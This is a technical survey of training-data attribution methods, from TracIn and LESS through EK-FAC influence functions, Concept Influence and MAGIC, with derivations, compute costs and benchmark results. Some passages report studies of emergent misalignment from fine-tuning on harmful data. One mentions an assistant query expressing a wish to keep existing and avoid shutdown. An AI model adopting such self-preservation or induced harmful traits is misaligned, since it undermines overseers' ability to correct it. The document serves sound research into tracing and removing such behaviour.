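Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the one-step score to a whole run. Their method, TracIn, adds up the predicted changes at every step that used the example:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t).$$

Here $q$ is the query and $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, predicted and actual loss changes at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

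This sum needs the weights at every step, which few developers save. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i).$$

Summing over checkpoints assumes that, between consecutive checkpoints, training used each example once and the learning rate stayed constant. It also assumes that an example's gradient at the checkpoint resembles its gradient when training used it. On the digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. A researcher who has only the checkpoint from the end of a post-training stage therefore has one of the less informative terms of the sum. With open data and code, the researcher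 can rerun the stage and save more checkpoints.

TracIn estimates how much the training steps on an example reduced the query's loss during the actual run. It takes the later weights as given, although removing the example would have changed them and the effect of every later step. One advantage of this is that when two examples are identical, each gets credit for its own steps, even if removing either one alone would change nothing.

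Storing gradients is a problem for large models because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. At two bytes per entry, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Storing one for each of Tülu 3's 939,344 SFT examples would take about 15 petabytes per checkpoint.

### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to instruction data and made the gradients small enough to store. They wanted to select training data for a particular skill, given a handful of examples of that skill. The method has four steps:

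1. Fine-tune the base model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate example's gradient with respect to the LoRA matrices only, and convert it into the update that the Adam optimizer would make.
3. Multiply the result by a fixed random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
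4. Compress the query gradients in the same way, average them within each task, and compare them with the stored vectors.

The score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the Adam update and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so a weight that usually has small gradients moves further than plain gradient descent would move it. It also carries over momentum from earlier batches. Computing $\Gamma$ therefore requires the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights.

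The warm-up mattered more than the Adam correction. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5% of about 270,000 examples and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Choosing the 5% at random gave 46.0, and using the 5% that LESS ranked highest gave 49.3. Skipping the warm-up and ranking examples by plain gradients from the base model gave 46.2. In a separate comparison that used all the data for the warm-up, plain gradients gave 49.7 and Adam updates gave 50.5.

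The compressed gradients took up 17.7 gigabytes, and computing them took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. With the same settings, the Tülu 3 SFT data would need about 62 gigabytes and, at the same rate per example, about 170 GPU-hours. That is less compute than the 272 GPU-hours used for the 8B model's SFT and DPO, and any number of later queries can reuse the stored gradients.

LESS uses cosine similarity because a plain dot product favors short responses. It averages the loss over a response's tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel in the average. If token gradients had magnitude 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the average over $n$ tokens would have magnitude $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for a 25-token refusal and 0.02 for a 2,500-token essay. A dot product would then give the refusal ten times the weight because of length alone. In Xia and colleagues' data, randomly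 chosen responses averaged 105 tokens, while those selected by dot product averaged between 11 and 20, depending on the benchmark. Models trained on these short responses did about as well as models trained on random ones. The cosine divides out the magnitude of both vectors, which raised accuracy on all three benchmarks.

But dividing out the size of a gradient also discards information about how far each example moved the weights. Tülu 3 sums the loss over tokens, so in the same idealized case the essay's gradient would be ten times larger than the refusal's and would move the weights further. A cosine treats the two as equal, so it no longer estimates the change in the measure. Normalization can also favor short texts. When *Under the Influence* used normalized gradients to trace facts in small models trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no finite verb, such as the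 dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a text that short, a single mention of the right name makes up much of the gradient.

LESS also relies on the assumptions that a short LoRA run resembles the full run and that the effects of examples add up, so two copies of an example count as twice as useful as one. Its main test shows that the selected examples are good to train on, not that they produced a behavior in an existing model. Researchers have since applied LESS to OLMo 2's preference data, where each training example is a pair of responses.

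### Influence functions and curvature

In a longer run, other examples counteract some of the changes that one example makes. If many examples depend on the first weight in the two-weight model, later steps will pull it back after one example pushes it, whereas a weight that few examples depend on will stay where it was pushed. Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to account for this. Frank Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

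The derivation assumes that training reached the unique minimum of the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$. Adding $z$ with a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to a new point $\theta(\epsilon)$, where the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\theta) = 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$. Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives

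$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

This is the one-step score with $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate. Adding one copy of an example to a dataset of $N$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing one to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

Suppose the curvature in the two-weight model is 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The example with gradient $(-1, 0)$ has an influence of 0.5. The example with gradient $(1, 1)$, which lowered the measure in the one-step calculation, now has an influence of $-(2\cdot\frac{1}{4} - 1\cdot\frac{1}{0.5}) = 1.5$. It pushes both weights down equally, but the second weight moves eight times as far before the rest of the data balances the push. Accounting for curvature therefore reverses the sign of this example's score and ranks it above the other example.

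Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore used a target that exists for any trained model. They looked for the new weights $\theta'$ that minimize

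$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta',\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on training example $i$ have moved from those of the trained model. The resulting score is $-\nabla\phi^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. The matrix $G$ approximates the Hessian and never has negative curvature, and the damping constant $\lambda$ makes the inverse exist. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the entries of $G$, the ranking returns to that of the plain dot product.

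This score estimates how the finished model would shift if it were pushed toward one example while otherwise staying close to its current weights and predictions. This estimate may differ from the effect of leaving the example out of training from the start, especially if the example mattered early in the run. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* instead differentiates through every training step.

### EK-FAC

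For a model with 8 billion weights, $G$ would have 64 billion billion entries. EK-FAC is an approximation that makes its inverse affordable. Take a layer whose weight matrix turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs. For a single token, the gradient of this matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input activations $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. EK-FAC uses this structure as follows:

1. Treat each weight matrix separately, ignoring how changes in one layer interact with changes in another.
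2. Run the model on training prompts, sample tokens from its own predictions, and record the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$. Treating $a$ and $s$ as independent allows these two small matrices to stand in for the layer's full curvature.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Combining them gives $M\times P$ directions in which the layer's weights can move.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. Older K-FAC skips this correction and multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ instead.
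5. Express the query gradient in these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and convert back.

The score, up to its sign, is the dot product of this adjusted query gradient with a training example's gradient. The stored matrices hold $M/P + P/M + 1$ numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square matrix and 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. To save memory on their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also divided each layer into blocks and ignored the interactions between them. For simplicity, they computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

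A single EK-FAC fit works for every query, whereas LiSSA, an older iterative method, can need thousands of steps per query. Either way, every candidate example still needs its own gradient. Computing these for all the pretraining data would take as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass. A full pass over SFT data takes roughly as much compute as one epoch of training, so complete rankings are feasible, and researchers have produced them for OLMo 3.

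In Grosse and colleagues' test on an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC, which includes the curvature term, predicted their local target better than the gradient dot product did. In a stricter test, *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact, and kept only the test cases that the full model alone got right. K-FAC, which also uses curvature, was best at recovering the removed sentences for all four constructions, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But accuracy varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best gradient method reached 30%, while the word-counting formula BM25 reached 100%. For facts, no gradient method exceeded 35%.

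A poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can give worse rankings than leaving it out. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) ranked 10,000 conversations, 66 of them toxic. By the area under the precision-recall curve, gradient similarity scored 0.631 and LESS 0.659, while DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian for LoRA weights, scored 0.152. These scores measure how well each method detects toxic conversations, and the order might differ if the methods were tested by retraining.

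### Why single queries favor surface resemblance

The same structure that makes EK-FAC possible explains why high-ranked examples often share words with the query. For one layer and one token from each text, the dot product of the gradients factors into

$$(a\cdot a')\,(s\cdot s').$$

The product for one layer and one pair of tokens is large when the layer receives similar inputs in both texts and reducing the loss requires similar changes to its outputs. Predicting the same next word in a similar context satisfies both conditions. The full score sums these products over all token pairs and layers, so every token of the query response contributes, including tokens unrelated to the behavior.

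A researcher studying the refusal "I can't help you write an email that pretends to come from a bank" may care only that it is a refusal, but its gradient also includes the changes that would make "email" and "bank" more probable. An ordinary example about bank emails can therefore outrank a refusal on another subject. An example that complies with the phishing request also shares much of this vocabulary, which may help explain why Jiao and colleagues found that gradient methods confused safe refusals with unsafe answers.

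Averaging the gradients of many queries reduces the problem. Suppose each query's gradient has a part of length 1 that all refusals share and a part of length 3 from its own subject matter. Averaging 36 queries on unrelated subjects leaves the shared part at length 1 and shrinks the subject-matter part to about 0.5. Averaging can't remove features that all the queries have in common, such as opening with "I'm sorry".

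The difference measure subtracts the gradient of a contrasting answer, which cancels the effect of wording that both answers share. For some of the constructions in *Under the Influence*, K-FAC found relevant sentences only with such a contrast. The contrast helped less with facts. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with only one name may still have contributed, because training on "Paris" more often makes a model more likely to give it as an answer.

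Gradient scores depend less on shared wording in larger models. Grosse and colleagues scored training texts against a query in which an assistant says it would prefer to "continue existing" and not be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts all shared short strings with the query, and one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal asks its crew to stay. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models lie between those sizes. These results come from pretraining data, so they may not carry over directly to SFT examples, which are more alike in format.

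Gradient rankings differ from text searches. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, those based on internal activations and those based on shared words. Where these groups did agree, the causes included overlapping words and artifacts of the prompt format. Agreement between a gradient ranking and a text search is therefore weak evidence that either has found the cause of a behavior.

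### Replacing the query with a concept

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues avoid this dependence on wording by using a probe in place of a particular answer. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of a probe for a trait such as "evil" in one layer, and $a(x;\theta)$ is that layer's activation vector on text $x$, the behavior measure becomes

$$\phi_{\mathbf{v}}(\theta) = \mathbf{v}\cdot a(x_{\text{test}};\theta).$$

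The rest of the influence function stays the same:

$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta).$$

A high score means that giving $z$ more weight would increase the trait's activation on the test text, whatever words the model goes on to produce. The choice of test text still affects the score, because the gradient depends on where the researcher measures the activation. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that a language-model judge had rated highest for the trait as test texts.

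In one example from Kowal and colleagues, the query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. The highest-ranked groups were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under ordinary influence functions, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality under Concept Influence.

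### From gradients to probe scores

Some attribution methods that need less compute only measure how strongly a training example activates a probe. *Concept Influence* derives two of these methods by simplifying the influence function in several steps. The version here keeps the minus sign that the published derivation drops.

**Ignore the curvature.** Setting $H$ to the identity matrix leaves the dot product of two gradients, as in the one-step score. Now let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^\top\mathbf{v}$, and the relevant part of the training gradient is $J_{\text{train}}^\top\nabla_a\ell(z)$, where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes

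$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \approx -\mathbf{v}^\top M\,\nabla_a\ell(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top.$$

Weights above the probe's layer don't contribute to the score because they can't affect that layer's activations. The notation treats each text as having a single activation vector, although every token has its own.

**This approximation ignores how the two texts share weights.** The matrix $M$ describes how a weight change that alters the activations on the training text also alters those on the test text. Replacing $M$ with the identity gives the score $-\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$, which no longer depends on the test text because that text entered only through $M$.

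**Replace the gradient with a difference in activations.** The vector $-\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more probable. The derivation assumes that this is roughly the direction from the activations on the model's own response $y'$ to those on the training response $y$. The result is the *projection difference*:

$$I_{\text{PD}}(z) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

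**Leave out the model's own response.** This avoids generating an answer to every training prompt and gives the *vector filter*, $\mathbf{v}\cdot a(x,y)$.

The last simplification can change the ranking considerably. Suppose one training response has an "evil" activation of 3.0, and the model's own answer has 2.9. Another response has 1.5, and the model's answer has 0.2. The vector filter ranks the first response higher, although training on it would teach the model little it doesn't already do. The projection difference ranks the second higher, by 1.3 to 0.1.

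The derivation explains why probe scores could track influence, but it doesn't bound the error. The true curvature and the true $M$ can be far from the identity, and replacing the gradient with an activation difference is plausible but doesn't follow algebraically. The probe scores therefore need to be tested empirically.

They are certainly faster. Kowal and colleagues timed the four methods on 1,000 training examples:

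| Method | Time in seconds | Estimated hours for the Tülu 3 SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 303 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 305 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 37 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 15 |

The last column estimates the time for 939,344 examples, assuming the same speed. The times for the two gradient methods exclude fitting the inverse curvature, so the full gap is larger.

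### How Concept Influence performed

Kowal and colleagues first tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were from 0 to 100.

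For evil behavior in Qwen, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Removing its highest-ranked examples reduced the trait more, and training on them alone increased it more. Training on the complete insecure-code mixture produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset selected by influence produced a score roughly ten times as high. As with any addition test, this doesn't show how much each example contributed to the original run.

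The lower-compute methods beat ordinary influence functions when the harmful examples resembled the behavior being tested, as with extreme opinions and bad medical advice. On the mathematics data, however, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The text of a wrong sum contains nothing overtly evil, so its activations may give a probe little to detect, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse. A gradient can reflect an effect of training that isn't visible in the text.

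No method performed best in every case. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that comparing each training response with the model's own answer helped identify examples that would increase the trait, because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5. For Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the probe-based methods on both traits. Influence functions and Concept Influence also ranked examples differently, although they differ only in the behavior measure. Their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

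The second test used OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2 to 3% are toxic. It is closer to ordinary post-training data because nobody planted the harmful examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn instruction-following, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Kowal and colleagues then trained on only the examples each method ranked as safest.

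The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data still scored 67 on MT-Bench and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better on subsets larger than 10% of the data. The safety differences are small on a 100-point scale, and some of the improvement could come from training on less data, which leaves a model closer to its starting score of 0.5. Toxic conversations also tend to contain recognizably toxic text, so a probe applied to the text may find most of them without any information about how training changed the model.

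## Can influence be followed through an entire post-training run?

A gradient from one checkpoint predicts the effect of the next small step, but a post-training run has thousands of steps, and each one changes the remaining effects of earlier steps. Researchers can account for this by differentiating through the whole run, from the finished model back to the first batch. On short fine-tuning runs, this method has predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. The predictions get worse as runs get longer and learning rates rise.

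### How later updates change an early effect

Suppose a researcher leaves the example $z$ out of the update at step $k$ and keeps everything else the same. With plain gradient descent, the weights then differ from the original run's by $\delta_{k+1} = \eta_k\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k)$, divided by the batch size if the loss is an average. At each later step $t$, the model computes its gradient at slightly different weights, and the Hessian $H_t$ of that batch's loss gives the change in the gradient to first order. The difference therefore evolves as

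$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\,\delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t.$$

Multiplying these factors together up to the last step $T$ gives the effect of the omission on the behavior measure:

$$\Delta\phi \approx \eta_k\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k).$$

This is SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019. The example's own contribution has the opposite sign. TracIn's step-by-step score amounts to leaving out the product.

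In the two-weight model from the previous section, the curvature was 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the learning rate was 0.1. Each later step therefore keeps 60% of a change to the first weight and 95% of a change to the second. After ten steps, 0.6% of the first change and 60% of the second remain. The example with gradient $(1,1)$ lowers the measure by 0.1 if it appears in the last step. If ten more steps follow, it raises the measure by 0.06, because its effect on the first weight has almost disappeared while much of its effect on the second remains. If the example appeared in every step of a very long run, its contributions would add up to 1.5, the value the influence function gave. An influence function therefore describes a run in which the curvature never changes and training has converged.

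Changes can also grow. Where the curvature is negative, say −0.05, each factor is 1.005, and the difference increases by 0.5% per step.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how the effect of training documents fades during an OLMo run. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B in Ai2's original data order but replaced a small part of the data with 7,814 new documents. They chose each new document at random from a matched pair and used the other as a control. Documents that appeared once in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates gained 0.084 in average log-probability per token by the next checkpoint but kept only 21% of that gain at the end of the run. Documents that appeared after update 20,000 gained only 0.022 but kept 82% of it. Because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, early documents changed the model more but then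 lost more of their effect, and both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Measuring the early documents' effect only at the next checkpoint would overstate their final effect almost fivefold.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official OLMo 2 post-training recipe. About 89% of the average gain remained after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. But individual pairs' gains before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32, so the later stages kept most of the average effect while changing which documents showed it. The study measured each document's own probability, which is much simpler than a habit such as refusal.

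### Following Adam as well as the weights

The product above describes plain gradient descent, but developers post-train with AdamW. Leaving aside weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, its update is

$$m_{t+1}=\beta_1 m_t+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=\beta_2 v_t+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient, $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. Removing an example changes all three. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only 10% of the example's gradient enters $m_t$ at its own step, and the rest of its effect through $m$ arrives over the following steps. Its effect through $v$ isn't proportional to the gradient, because the gradient is squared and then appears under a square root in the denominator.

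Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026) derived a version called AdamW-influence, which follows the weights and both of AdamW's running averages together. To test it, they left single examples out of single updates, continued training, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the rank correlation was 0.73 with AdamW-influence and 0.37 with SGD-influence. AdamW-influence did better in all twelve combinations of model and learning rate that they report.

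### MAGIC and the REPLAY algorithm

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, scores every example in one pass by working backward from the behavior measure. Working forward would take a separate calculation for each example, or 939,344 for the Tülu 3 SFT data. The scores form a metagradient, which is the gradient of the behavior measure with respect to the examples' importance weights, taken through every step of training.

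Let the state $s_t = (\theta_t, m_t, v_t)$ contain everything the optimizer carries from one step to the next, and let $h_t$ be the update that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. The algorithm for computing the metagradient, REPLAY, works as follows:

1. Train the model with a fixed data order and save some of the states.
2. Compute $u_T = \nabla_{s_T}\phi$, which describes how the measure would respond to a small change in each number in the final state.
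3. Take the last update, and recover the state $s_t$ before it and the batch it used.
4. For each example $i$ in the batch, compute the derivative of $u_{t+1}\cdot h_t$ with respect to its importance weight $w_i$, and add the result to the example's score.
5. Compute the derivative of the same product with respect to $s_t$. This gives $u_t$, the measure's sensitivity to the state one step earlier.
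6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier update until the first.

For plain gradient descent, step 4 adds $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t)\cdot u_{t+1}$ to the score, and step 5 gives $u_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,u_{t+1}$. REPLAY therefore builds the same product as SGD-influence, starting from the other end. It doesn't need to write out the Hessian $H_t$, because automatic differentiation can compute its product with a vector directly.

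If $\beta_i$ is the finished score of example $i$, MAGIC predicts that removing a group $G$ will change the measure by $-\sum_{i\in G}\beta_i$. The scores are exact derivatives, but the prediction is approximate because it assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate as the group's importance weights go from 1 to 0.

### The instruction-tuning test

In the published test closest to post-training, Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on about 270,000 examples. The examples came from four instruction datasets that Xia and colleagues had already used for LESS: Flan V2, a set of chain-of-thought answers, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Ilyas and Engstrom measured behavior by the model's loss on each of 32 questions from MMLU.

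When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, a measure called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). EK-FAC and TRAK, another method based on gradients near the end of training, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the changes about right, while the other methods were off by orders of magnitude. Every retraining used the same data order, which favors MAGIC because the other two methods don't take that order into account.

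MAGIC's score fell as the share of removed examples rose toward 20%. This limit matters for refusals because removing all the safety data from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture shrinks the mixture by about 12%.

### Storage and compute

Working backward through training requires the states in reverse order. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each state includes the weights and Adam's two averages for each weight, or 21 billion numbers in total. At 4 bytes per number, that is 84 gigabytes. Saving the state at each of 3,000 steps, slightly fewer than in the SFT run of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, would take 252 terabytes.

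REPLAY instead stores a few states and recomputes the others from them as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of stored states grows as $\log T$ and the recomputation grows as $T\log T$. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* documents an open-source implementation with a simpler scheme, which by default saves a state every $\sqrt{T}$ steps.

| States saved over 3,000 steps | Number | Storage for a 7B model |
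|---|---|---|
| Every state | 3,000 | 252 TB |
| At intervals of $\sqrt{T}$ | about 55 | 4.6 TB |
| $\log_2 T$ | about 12 | 1 TB |

LoRA greatly reduces these figures because only the small added matrices change and need saving. Bergson can also split a model across several GPUs and score individual tokens. A researcher could use token scores to ask whether the opening words of a refusal in the training data mattered more than the explanation after them.

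Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute for one metagradient at three to five times that of training the model in practice. For a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries, TRAK and EK-FAC become faster, because their compute hardly increases with each new query, while the metagradient method needs another replay. The SFT run of the 8B Tülu 3 model took 192 GPU-hours, so one replay would take roughly 580 to 960. Attributing 500 prompts separately would take 290,000 to 480,000 GPU-hours, more than pretraining OLMo 3 7B took.

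### One replay for many queries

A researcher who wants to explain refusal in general can average the gradients of 500 queries and run one replay from that average, instead of one replay per query. Because differentiation is linear, this returns the average of the 500 metagradients.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used MAGIC in this way. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on 118 Wikipedia passages edited by animal-welfare advocates and 118 unrelated passages, then scored the passages against 80 questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs with different data orders, the ten most influential passages all came from the advocates' edits. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance. The two groups of passages differed in subject as well as origin, so the result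 shows that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare, whoever wrote it. Each run also had only 59 steps, with four passages per batch.

Averaging hides differences between queries. If a training example raises the log-probability of refusing on 250 prompts and lowers it equally on 250 others, its average score is zero. This could easily happen with contrastive safety data, which teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others that resemble them.

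Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, developed two methods that estimate separate scores for many queries from fewer replays. The scores form a table $Y$ with one row per query and one column per training example. A replay can start from any weighted combination of the query gradients, and it returns the same combination of the rows of $Y$. After several replays, the methods approximate each row as closely as possible from the measured combinations. Finding the best approximation takes one extra pass forward through training per replay.

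MAGE and SPELL measure different combinations. MAGE follows the directions in which the query gradients vary most. This gives the most accurate table overall, but queries with large gradients dominate it. SPELL starts the same way, then rescales the queries so that each counts about equally. The difference is large in practice. In one experiment, the strongest row was more than seven orders of magnitude larger than the weakest.

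Chen and colleagues tested both methods by fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter model for 256 steps on short children's stories, with 500 queries and 1% of the examples removed:

| Replays for 500 queries | MAGE, LDS | SPELL, LDS | Random combinations, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With all 500 replays, MAGIC scored 0.995. MAGE trails random combinations because LDS weights every query equally, but it reconstructs the table more accurately than SPELL. SPELL's 100 replays take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, excluding forward passes. A researcher could use that compute to retrain on hundreds of random subsets and measure their effects directly. For a behavior that one number can represent, a single averaged replay is more practical.

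### Learning rate and length of the run

The product of $(I-\eta_t H_t)$ factors is accurate only while the altered run stays close to the original. Larger steps increase the error made at each update, and a longer run gives the errors more time to accumulate. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, a set of instruction examples, at three learning rates and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects:

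| Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

Actual SFT runs use higher learning rates than those in the table. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the OLMo 3 7B Instruct recipe, they used an SFT learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, which is 13 times the highest rate in the table and 160 times the lowest. The OLMo 2 1B recipe that Banaei and colleagues followed uses $3\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. Preference training uses lower rates. The two groups used $1\times10^{-6}$ and $2.5\times10^{-6}$ for DPO, both within the table's range.

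However, predictions don't fail at a single learning rate. GPT-2 reached 0.73 at $10^{-4}$, while the Gemma test reached 0.97 with a peak rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, although it used LoRA, which changes far fewer weights. The table gives reason to doubt that replaying a full OLMo SFT run would be accurate, but we can't use it to predict the score. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so it could help identify unreliable scores.

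The clearest failure to follow influence through a full run comes from Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and tried to trace the loss on held-out arithmetic problems to 512-token blocks of training data. The models started from random weights and were learning a new skill, so this wasn't post-training.

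For the 86-million-parameter model, the running metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$. Standard single precision can only hold numbers up to about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Capping the metagradient's size during the backward pass made every score finite, but the scores still didn't predict retraining. Capping also distorts the balance between early and late steps, so the scores were no longer exact derivatives.

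Shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints, trained for a limited number of steps, and attributed the loss at the end of that window:

| Model | Steps attributed | Blocks per step | LDS with 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86M | 30,518 (full run, capped) | about 64 | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
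| 86M | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 152M | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Plain gradient dot products from one checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on six of the short windows, so following the updates made a real difference there. The number of steps and the batch size often changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. A window with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08.

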